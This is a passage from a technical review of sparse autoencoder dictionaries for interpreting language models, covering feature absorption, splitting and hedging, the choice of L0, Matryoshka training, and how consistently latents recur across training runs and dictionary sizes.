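On Qwen3-8B, with width, L0, training tokens and explained variance matched, the accuracy of the single best latent at detecting a labelled concept rose from 0.667 to 0.808, or to 0.813 when each latent had its own $a$. These are averages over three training runs, and the differences between runs were small. The gain was largest for recognising human and programming languages, but the ordinary encoder remained better at sentiment. Automated interpretability ratings hardly changed.

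On the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, the ordinary dictionary in this test produced reconstructions that were 9.5 times too long. Naihin and Stambler found the same fault in a dictionary that others had trained. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length one before encoding it, so their dictionaries should already avoid much of the problem. Gemma Scope and Anthropic's recipe divide all activations by a single constant, which preserves the differences in length between tokens, so they have more to gain.

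The TopK rule has its own weakness, which is that rare latents can become less reliable as $k$ increases. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active when the text is reworded. They trained dictionaries on GPT-2 at three widths and three values of $k$, with three runs of each. For rare latents, those active on 0.5 to 5% of activations, this rate fell from 0.645 at $k=32$ to 0.497 at $k=128$. Width made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved over the same range of $k$, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction error would have selected the dictionary with the least reliable rare latents.

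With a larger $k$, the last latent selected and the first one left out have nearly equal scores, so a small change in wording can swap them. Among active latents closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out when the text was paraphrased, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps a text's active latents ranked above the closest-scoring inactive latents on the paraphrase. It raised the reliability of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points on texts not used to design the method, with little change in reconstruction.

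The repair is both trained and tested on paraphrases, so some improvement was to be expected. Some latents also respond to particular words, and those should switch off when the words change. The dictionaries were small by current standards, with at most 12,288 latents and 10 million training tokens. Reliability was lower at 10 million tokens than at 200,000, and nobody has yet reported how far it falls over the billions of tokens that commonly used dictionaries are trained on.

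## Why does a well-trained dictionary still split, absorb and merge features?

Better training can revive dead latents and bring an encoder closer to the best code, but it can't remove a defect that lowers the training loss, because a better optimiser finds that defect more reliably. Researchers have named three such defects. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a general one as the dictionary grows. In feature absorption, a general latent stays inactive on inputs where a more specific latent has taken over. In feature hedging, a dictionary with too few latents merges correlated features into one.

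### Absorption lowers the penalty without harming reconstruction

Absorption arises when one feature (the child) occurs only together with another (the parent). For example, the feature for the word "short" occurs only with the feature for starting with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proves that the L1 penalty then favours a dictionary in which the parent's latent does not fire when the child is present.

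Suppose the child occurs on 20% of inputs, always with the parent, and the parent occurs alone on another 30%. Both features have strength 1, and their directions $f_p$ and $f_c$ are perpendicular unit vectors. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature. An absorbing dictionary changes the child latent's decoder direction to $f_p+f_c$, so this latent alone reconstructs both features. The parent latent's decoder direction is still $f_p$, but its encoder direction becomes $f_p-f_c$, which gives zero when both features are present.

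| Input | Share of inputs | Faithful code (parent latent, child latent) | Absorbing code (parent latent, child latent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 30% | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Parent and child | 20% | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Neither | 50% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Expected sum of values | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the absorbing one has the lower loss for any positive $\lambda$. The proof also covers the cases in between. If the child latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's direction, the expected penalty is

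$$\lambda\,\big[\,0.2\,(2-\delta)+0.3\,\big],$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. Gradient descent therefore has a downhill path from the faithful dictionary to the absorbing one.

Fixing decoder directions at length one reduces the gain from absorption but doesn't eliminate it. The vector $f_p+f_c$ has length $\sqrt2$, so the child latent must take the value $\sqrt2$ instead of 1, and the absorbing code's average L1 norm is $0.3+0.2\sqrt2\approx0.58$. Methods that limit the number of active latents also favor absorption, because it lowers L0 from 0.7 to 0.5. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a small simulation with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty.

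The parent latent's decoder direction stays exactly right throughout, so a comparison of directions would miss the gap.

The gap can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied in the simulations, its latent had a value of 0.22 on inputs where both features had strength 1, and switched off completely where the parent's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent's value on inputs with both features was 0.67 instead of 1. The post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that forcing the encoder and decoder to share weights removes absorption in simulations of this kind. This makes sense because absorption requires a latent whose encoder and decoder directions differ.

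### The word "short" in Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, using a task with known answers. Each prompt gave a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the first letter from the residual stream at the new word. For each letter, they then found the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder direction best matched the probe.

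In one dictionary at layer 3, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S-words it activates on, was 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could name its first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead.

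Latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent usually does, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for S over other letters far more than removing any other latent did. When the researchers repeated the test after deleting the probe's direction from latent 1085, the effect disappeared. The model was evidently using the "starts with S" component inside the latent for "short".

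The absorption rate measures how common such cases are. It is the fraction of tokens, among those whose first letter the probe identifies correctly, on which all of the letter's main latents are inactive and one other latent, aligned with the probe, has a much larger causal effect than the rest. The measure misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the role, so it probably underestimates the problem. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has moved information about the letter to a later token.

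Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including L1 and TopK dictionaries on other small models, and found it more often in wider and sparser ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test on Gemma-2-2B, in which a BatchTopK dictionary with an L0 of 40 had an absorption rate of 0.49. Spelling suits this test because every word has exactly one first letter, but it is only one hierarchy, and rates for others could be quite different.

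### Why splitting has no natural end

Splitting is often harmless. In another Gemma Scope dictionary, one latent activated on words that start with a capital L and another on words that start with a lowercase l. Both are easy to recognise. Whether the split or unsplit version is more useful depends on the question, although a circuit needs more nodes when its features are split.

The trouble is that sparsity rewards splitting at every level. If an activation uses several latents with unit directions $d_i$ and values $z_i$, a single new latent pointed straight at their sum can replace them all. Its value is the length of that sum, and by the triangle inequality

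$$\Big\|\sum_i z_i d_i\Big\| \;\le\; \sum_i z_i .$$

The sparsity penalty for two perpendicular features of strength 1 is $2\lambda$ if they have separate latents and about $1.41\lambda$ if they share one. With enough spare latents, the loss is therefore lower with a "red triangle" latent than with separate "red" and "triangle" latents, even if colour and shape are independent in the model. Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition. It can continue until every direction in which the data lie has its own latent.

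Features can also split when there is nothing meaningful to split. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) trained dictionaries on GPT-2 Small's activations from sentences in which one named person gives something to another. For properties with only two possible values, the dictionaries tended to learn far more than two latents, without a clear interpretation. They reproduced the effect in a simulation where activations came from two Gaussian clusters. The natural dictionary has one latent per cluster, but a dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two.

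Random latents can achieve a lower loss than one latent per cluster, which describes the cluster's centre but leaves the scatter around it unexplained. If an extra latent's direction has an inner product $s > \lambda/2$ with the unexplained part, switching that latent on at its best value lowers the loss by $(s-\lambda/2)^2$. Among 1,000 random directions, some can line up with a given activation's scatter well enough to meet this condition. A larger $\lambda$ would discourage this, but it would also suppress weak but real features.

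### Narrow dictionaries hedge

Using a narrower dictionary to limit splitting and absorption can cause latents to mix correlated features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when a feature has no latent of its own, training can lower the squared error by adding part of that feature to a latent that correlates with it.

In the earlier example, suppose there is only one latent, and that it takes the value 1 whenever the parent is present. If its decoder direction is $f_p$, it misses the child completely on 20% of inputs, for an expected squared error of 0.2. If its direction is $f_p+a f_c$, the expected error is

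$$0.3\,a^2+0.2\,(1-a)^2,$$

which is smallest at $a=0.4$, where it equals 0.12. The best latent therefore always adds some of the child, including on inputs where the child is absent.

Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs on two artificial features and found the same behaviour. When one feature was the parent of the other, the latent contained a component of the child about a quarter as large as its component of the parent. Strengthening the L1 penalty didn't help, because the mixed latent is active no more often than a pure one. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent contained a negative component of the other feature. The latent represented a single feature only when the two were independent, or when their correlation was weak and positive and the penalty was high. Hedging also lowers the loss of an SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights, so sharing weights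 does not remove hedging, although it removed absorption in simulations.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible part of the loss | Sparsity | Reconstruction |
| Features affected | A parent and child that both have latents | Correlated features, one of which has no latent |
| Effect on the general latent | The encoder changes and the decoder stays correct | The encoder and decoder change together |
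| Gets worse as the dictionary becomes | Wider | Narrower |

To measure hedging in language models, the team added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training both the extended and the original version. If the old latents had been carrying parts of missing features, they should lose those parts once the features get their own latents. The team measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was severe in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer and declined with width, but persisted at 65,536. In one case, the old latent that lost the most to a new latent for stylesheet links in web pages was one for the HTML attribute "rel", which such links use.

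Squared error also favours large features over small ones. Makelov and colleagues examined an attention head in which the giver's and the recipient's names had similar effects on the output, but the recipient's name took up slightly more of the activation. Their dictionaries found latents for many recipients' names but few givers' names. When they shrank the recipient features, more latents for givers' names appeared.

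### The wrong L0 mixes features at any width

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still mix features if its L0, the average number of latents active per input, is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built activations from 50 perpendicular features whose occurrences were correlated, with 11 present on average. BatchTopK dictionaries recovered all the features at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, latents also contained positive components of features that tended to occur with their own feature and negative components of features that tended not to. At an L0 of 18, some latents also mixed features, but many were still correct.

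At the low setting, the mixed dictionary reconstructed better than a dictionary built from the true features and restricted to the same L0, with a squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum when L0 is below its true value. In a smaller simulation, they started training from the correct dictionary with L0 set to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, and training moved away from it. The correct dictionary would therefore look worse than a wrong one on the usual plots of reconstruction against sparsity.

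Starting training with too low an L0 also did lasting harm. Many latents stayed wrong when L0 began at 2 and rose gradually to 11, whereas the dictionary recovered when L0 began at 20 and fell to 11.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that contain parts of the same features have more similar decoder directions, and in the simulation this average was lowest at the true L0. For dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of latents also detected labelled concepts best when L0 was near that point. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so on this evidence they are too sparse.

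An L0 of 200 isn't necessarily right for every purpose. In one Gemma layer the average was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it is more useful for ruling out low values than for finding an optimum. Gemma Scope's first-letter latents worked best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, and the best value differed between letters. In Huang and colleagues' paraphrase tests, rare latents also did better at lower values. A single L0 probably can't suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents were active too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU dictionaries, which have a separate threshold for each latent, got worse more slowly at high L0.

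### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived several of these defects from one argument. The paper leaves out the encoder, assumes that every activation gets its best code under the L1 objective, and asks what must hold at any local minimum. One of the resulting conditions concerns pairs of latents. If $\mu_j$ is the mean value of latent $j$, and this latent is inactive on some inputs, then

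$$\min_{z_i=0}\frac{z_j}{\mu_j}-1\;\;\le\;\;-\cos(d_i,d_j)\;\;\le\;\;\max_{z_i=0}\frac{z_j}{\mu_j}-1 ,$$

where the minimum and maximum run over the inputs on which latent $i$ is inactive. The full condition treats all latents at once and is stricter.

Independent sparse features easily satisfy the condition, because while one is inactive the other still ranges from zero to well above its mean, so the limits include every possible cosine. A parent and child violate it. The child's latent is inactive whenever the parent's is, so both limits equal $-1$. The cosine would have to be 1, so the two latents would have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain "dog" and "labrador" as separate latents if the second is active only when the first is. Weakening the penalty doesn't help, because its coefficient $\lambda$ does not appear in the condition.

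Absorption restores the balance because, in the absorbing code from the earlier example, the child latent ranges from zero to five times its mean while the parent latent is inactive, so the limits are $-1$ and 4, which allow any angle. Splitting "dog" into separate breeds works the same way, because the new latents are never active together. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which the general latent covers whatever the specific ones do not.

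A related condition determines what an optimal dictionary can leave out. If "labrador" has no latent and occurs only with "dog", the "dog" latent must take on part of the labrador direction. This is called hedging. The theory also explains why dictionaries on Gemma 2 contain pairs of frequently active latents with opposite directions. Latents can't be negative, so a quantity that varies on most inputs needs one latent for high values and another for low values. Dorrell showed that two latents are always enough for data that lie along a single line, and that one is enough if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time. With unlimited width, the best dictionary has a latent for every ray along which data lie, as expected from the triangle inequality.

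Dorrell then tested a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. On web text like its training data, none of the about 14 million pairs among 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated the condition. English Wikipedia produced no violations either, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. Activations from other layers also produced violations, and there were more of them the farther the layer was from layer 8. One latent that marked French loan words in English text was active so widely in French text that it became the parent of a latent for a grammatical word.

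The clean result on training data shows that training came close to optimizing its objective, but leaves open whether the latents match the model's features. The failures on other data are a warning for anyone who applies a dictionary to unfamiliar text. Meeting Dorrell's conditions is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. Dorrell derived them for the L1 objective, so they may not apply to TopK or JumpReLU dictionaries.

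### Matryoshka training

If the objective is at fault, one can change it. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, require small parts of the dictionary to work without the rest. Bussmann and colleagues arranged 65,536 latents in order and chose five cut-offs, at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes one sparse code with BatchTopK, as usual.
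2. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone, and the squared error goes into the loss.
3. The decoder adds the contribution of the next group and records the error again, until it has used all 65,536 latents.
4. Training minimises the sum of the five errors, plus the usual auxiliary term for dead latents.

In formula, with $\hat h_m$ the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents,

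$$\mathcal L=\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\|h-\hat h_m\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{aux}} .$$

Suppose the first group contains the parent latent of the running example and the second contains the child latent. With the faithful code, the first group misses only the child on the 20% of inputs that contain both features, so its expected error is 0.2. With the absorbing code, it misses both features on those inputs, so its expected error is 0.4. The full dictionary reconstructs perfectly with either code, so the nested loss is now lower for the faithful one.

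On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, Matryoshka training cut the first-letter absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. The Matryoshka dictionary needed an average of one latent per letter to capture the first letter, while the BatchTopK dictionary needed three. Bussmann and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a small model trained on children's stories. As ordinary dictionaries grew from 300 to 1,000 latents, a latent for female words stopped responding to "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents kept both the latent for female words and the one for "Lily".

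The drawbacks of Matryoshka training were modest. Explained variance fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. At higher L0, the model predicted about as well from Matryoshka reconstructions as from those of other methods. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka dictionaries recovered true features best, despite their poor reconstruction.

However, the smallest group is itself a narrow dictionary, so it hedges. In the running example, changing the parent latent's direction to $f_p+0.25f_c$ lowers the summed error from 0.2 to 0.15, so the faithful code still isn't optimal. *Feature Hedging* makes this objection and proposes giving the smaller groups less weight. Absorption subtracts some of the child from the parent's encoder and hedging adds some, so the right weight can make the two effects roughly cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the weight by 0.75 for each step towards the smallest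 group improved most measures over both ordinary training and standard Matryoshka training. No single weight can balance the two effects for every parent and child, because both effects depend on how often each feature occurs.

Another objection to Matryoshka training is that the researcher decides how many latents belong to each level of the hierarchy before knowing anything about the model's features. Latents are placed in the first group according to how much squared error they remove, so common and large features go there whether or not they function as general features in the model. A rare feature with several children may end up in the same group as its children, where the nested loss protects it less. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the cut-offs at random during training, which avoids fixed levels, but this scored slightly worse and still puts the latents in a single order.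 *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nested loss doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another training run.

### When is a merged latent an error?

A latent that combines two properties may describe the model correctly. If the properties always occur together and every later layer responds only to their combination, the model has one feature, and separating them would impose a human distinction. The training objective rewards merging whether the model has one feature or two, so a merged latent doesn't show which is the case. Similarly, Dorrell's result for hierarchies is that an optimal dictionary excludes parent and child features whatever the model does, so their absence from a dictionary is no evidence that the model lacks them.

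Interventions can provide evidence about whether a merger is an error. For "short", removing the "starts with S" direction from the merged latent removed the latent's effect on spelling, and the same direction carried the first letter of other S-words. This suggests that the model uses a common feature that the dictionary hid, and so that the merger was an error. If later layers responded differently to the S component of "short" than to that of other words, a latent specific to "short" would be the better description. The same test would apply to "red triangle", by changing the colour component and leaving the shape alone.

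Mergers due to a low L0 or a narrow dictionary are easier to judge. They follow correlations in the training text, and in the simulations they arose from features that were separate by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that includes a negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature, because the two rarely occur together. The negative of a feature's direction may not represent anything in the model. Strengthening such a latent can therefore push the activation into a state that never occurs on ordinary text, which may partly explain why steering with individual latents often works less well than hoped.

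## Do different training runs and dictionary sizes find the same features?

Absorption and hedging follow from the training objective, so they should appear in every run. But two runs with the same settings and data can produce different latents, because an SAE's loss has many local minima and the random seed that sets the starting weights affects which one training reaches. Someone who trains only one dictionary therefore can't tell which of its latents another run would have found. Changing the dictionary's width also changes which latents it learns.

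### How to match latents

Latent 17 in one dictionary has no special relation to latent 17 in another, so any comparison has to begin by pairing latents up. Most researchers compare decoder directions and treat two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. They still have to choose a rule for forming the pairs, and that choice can change the result a good deal. Suppose runs A and B each learn four latents, with these cosine similarities:

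| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| A2 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| A4 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The simplest rule, best match, pairs each latent in A with its closest neighbour in B, even if that neighbour is already paired with another latent. A1, A2 and A3 pass the threshold, so A shares 75% of its latents. Matching from B to A gives 50%, because only B1 and B3 pass the threshold.

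One-to-one matching allows each latent in only one pair. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, in this case A1 with B1, A2 with B2, A3 with B3 and A4 with B4. Two of the four pairs pass the threshold, so the match rate is 50%. A stricter rule, exclusive matching, also discards any pair in which either latent has a second neighbour above the threshold. It rejects the pair A1 and B1 because A2 is also close to B1, which leaves one pair of four, or 25%.

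The rules disagree here because A1 and A2 are near-duplicates. On the real dictionaries researchers have checked, best match and Hungarian matching give almost the same answer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) match the encoder and decoder directions separately, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

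All of these rules compare only directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a stricter standard, calling an SAE identifiable only if independent runs on unlimited data would yield approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. It notes that the codes often differ between runs even when the dictionaries look fairly stable.

### How much two runs agree

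Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M (32,768 latents each) and 30% for Llama 3 8B (131,072 latents each). Most latents had either a close counterpart in the other dictionary or no good match. When they trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

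Latents without a counterpart in the other run are harder to interpret on average, but many are still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity with 87% accuracy. The most similar latent in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to word fragments. A single run can evidently miss interpretable latents that another run finds.

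Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell with wider dictionaries or higher $k$ and rose with longer training. Very small dictionaries agree well. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a dictionary of 15 latents from five seeds and matched 93.3% of them on average.

TopK dictionaries agreed less than ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, even at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in the settings they chose. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) mention different numbers of dead latents as a possible reason for the conflict. They also point out that some papers on stability change the starting weights between runs, while others change only the order of the data, which is a much less demanding test. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every Gemma Scope dictionary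 began from the same seed, so similarity between those dictionaries, for instance from one layer to the next, may partly come from their shared starting point.

### Which latents come back

A percentage for the whole dictionary conceals large differences between latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, $k=64$ and a billion tokens. They took one run as the reference and estimated for each of its latents how often a similar one appears elsewhere:

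$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i,d_j^{(r)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big],$$

where $d_j^{(r)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in run $r$. The average was about 0.75. That is also the average share of latents with a best match in another run, so it looks much better than the 42% on Pythia. However, the dictionaries were half as wide, came from a different part of a different model, and did not have to meet the condition on encoder directions.

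About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mostly concerned spelling, such as words beginning with "wr", while stable latents tended to respond to phrases and grammatical roles, such as expressions of purpose like "so as to". Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 could classify latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

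To compare the importance of stable and unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues set random groups of each to zero, using four unstable latents for every stable one because the unstable ones were less active. Removing the unstable latents barely changed explained variance and only modestly affected GPT-2's predictions. Removing the stable latents harmed both far more. Stability also depended on the language model's training. When the team trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared across runs, although many still received descriptions that predicted their activity well.

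Longer training helped only up to a point. Between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. The training method made a larger difference:

| Method | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
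| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

These results support Paulo and Belrose on the stability of L1 dictionaries. Poorer reconstruction does not explain the whole difference in stability, because the ReLU dictionary with an L0 of 91 is more stable than the TopK dictionary with an L0 of 32 and reconstructs about as well. However, the ReLU dictionary needs nearly three times as many active latents to reach that level of reconstruction.

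A latent can recur across training runs and still be wrong. If absorption lowers the loss, independent runs will tend to absorb the same features, and their latents will match. Agreement between seeds therefore helps rule out accidents of a single run, but not errors that the training objective favors.

### One feature, many equally good dictionaries

Some disagreement between runs may come from features that no single direction can represent. Suppose the model represents the time of day as a point on a circle in a plane of activation space. Three latents in that plane, pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, can reconstruct every point on the circle, because each point is a non-negative mixture of two neighbouring directions.

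Rotating all three latents by 60° gives a new dictionary that also reconstructs every point. If the data are spread evenly around the circle, its average sparsity is the same too, so the training objective doesn't favor either dictionary. Both dictionaries describe the same plane and differ only in how they divide it up. But each new latent is 60° from the nearest old one, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so under the usual threshold the dictionaries would have no features in common. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues (2026) for the general argument that a multi-dimensional concept can have several valid sets of latents, so different seeds should be expected to produce different sets.

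They tested whether this mechanism could produce their results using 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. Nearly every run recovered the first eighty, but the twenty in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although the runs recovered similar subspaces for them.

GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also captured most of the variation among the unstable latents of the other runs. These latents spread over an effective 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The evidence is weaker than in the artificial case, because sharing a subspace of several hundred dimensions is a much less specific match between runs than sharing a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that some unstable latents may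 have other causes.

### Does a larger dictionary find the same features?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary size yields a canonical set of features. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its members breaks down into smaller ones).

The team tested completeness by stitching, which moves latents from a large dictionary into a small one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the latent is novel because it carries information the small dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the small dictionary already had that information, so the new latent has to replace the most similar latents rather than be added alongside them. Testing every combination would take too long, so the team sorted latents by their highest cosine similarity to the small dictionary,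 with a cut-off of 0.7 on GPT-2. They went from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping groups of related ones. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average, so the small dictionaries were incomplete. Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several smaller-dictionary latents at once, as expected if sparsity favors combining features.

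Leask and colleagues then used meta-SAEs to test whether latents are atomic. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, so it rewrites each latent as a sparse sum of more general ones. A latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled latents from smaller dictionaries. They conclude that training ever larger dictionaries is unlikely to reach a canonical set of features, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

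Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about scale. They assume that every activation is exactly $h=Az$, where the columns of $A$ are the directions of $M$ atomic features and at most $K$ entries of $z$ are non-zero. The directions must also be distinct enough for $h$ to determine $z$. They proved that if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly using fewer than $K$ latents at a time. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents must sometimes use at least $2K$ at once.

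Real dictionaries are too small to hold every feature, so a further theorem covers those. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atomic feature $i$ occurs, with features numbered from the most to the least common. A dictionary of $m$ latents whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \;\ge\; C\sum_{j>m}p_j ,$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The sum covers the features that would be left out if the dictionary held only the $m$ most common. As $m$ grows the sum shrinks, so the guarantee reaches further down the list and never drops a feature it already covered. The theorem requires the right sparsity and assumes that no feature always occurs with another, though a separate version allows hierarchies.

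Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from this and tested them on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Their TopK dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents.

1. Many latents in a small dictionary should have counterparts in every larger one. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 did.
2. Dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. Pairs shared 26 to 59% of their latents, while the principal components of the same datasets mostly shared about 1% and never more than 15%.
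3. Large enough dictionaries should recover parent and child features together. On hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, average detection was best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level.

The third prediction appears to contradict the earlier finding that absorption gets worse with width. In some cases, a latent for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew but recovered at the largest sizes. This dip disappeared when the team gave the smaller dictionaries the same $k$ as the largest, which suggests that the main cause was an L0 that was too low. Dorrell's result against parent and child pairs was derived for the L1 penalty, so it may not hold for these TopK dictionaries.

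Peng and colleagues also trained some of the dictionaries again from another seed:

| Latents | Matched in another run of the same size | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

As dictionaries get wider, the percentage of latents that two seeds share falls, while the number they share rises from 470 to 17,856. Paulo and Belrose also found the falling percentage and conclude from it that dictionaries diverge with scale, whereas Peng and colleagues focus on the growing number of shared latents. Both descriptions fit the table. The latents that a wider dictionary adds are mostly rarer, and in both Peng's and Gerasimov's experiments, rarer latents were less likely to reappear.

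Breaking a latent into others doesn't show that those others are more fundamental to the model, because decomposition works in both directions between large and small dictionaries. Leask and colleagues broke the latents of a large dictionary into those of smaller ones. Peng and colleagues did the reverse. They took a latent from a 4,096-latent dictionary that responded to various kinds of "transform" and wrote it as a mixture of latents from the largest dictionary, including one for the *Transformers* films and one for electrical transformers. As with merged latents, testing which are more fundamental would require interventions on the model.

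The successful predictions are also not decisive. The theorem does not fix $C$, so it predicts that many latents will persist, but not whether the share will be 20% or 90%. If common features follow a power law with $p_i$ proportional to $1/i^2$, the number guaranteed to persist grows only as $\sqrt m$, far more slowly than the dictionary. Any method that reliably picks out frequent patterns might pass the same tests, whether or not atomic features exist. The experiments also did not include residual streams, where most SAEs operate.

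Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary one-dimensional features can trace out a curve if their activity is correlated. In their dictionaries, small groups of latents reproduced curves for dates and colours. So a curve in the activations does not prove that the model lacks separate features along it, although several ways of dividing the curve may still score equally well on the training objective.

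### Can training be made more repeatable?

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict condition across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left about 90% of the latents dead. At $k=40$, 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared latents rose from fewer than about 330 to roughly 600. Small dictionaries agree more even without the penalty, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable size. They did not test this by training an ordinary dictionary of 1,700 latents.

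Archetypal SAEs tie the dictionary to the data. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, ran k-means clustering on the activations of vision models and built every decoder direction from the cluster centres:

$$D = WC+\Lambda ,$$

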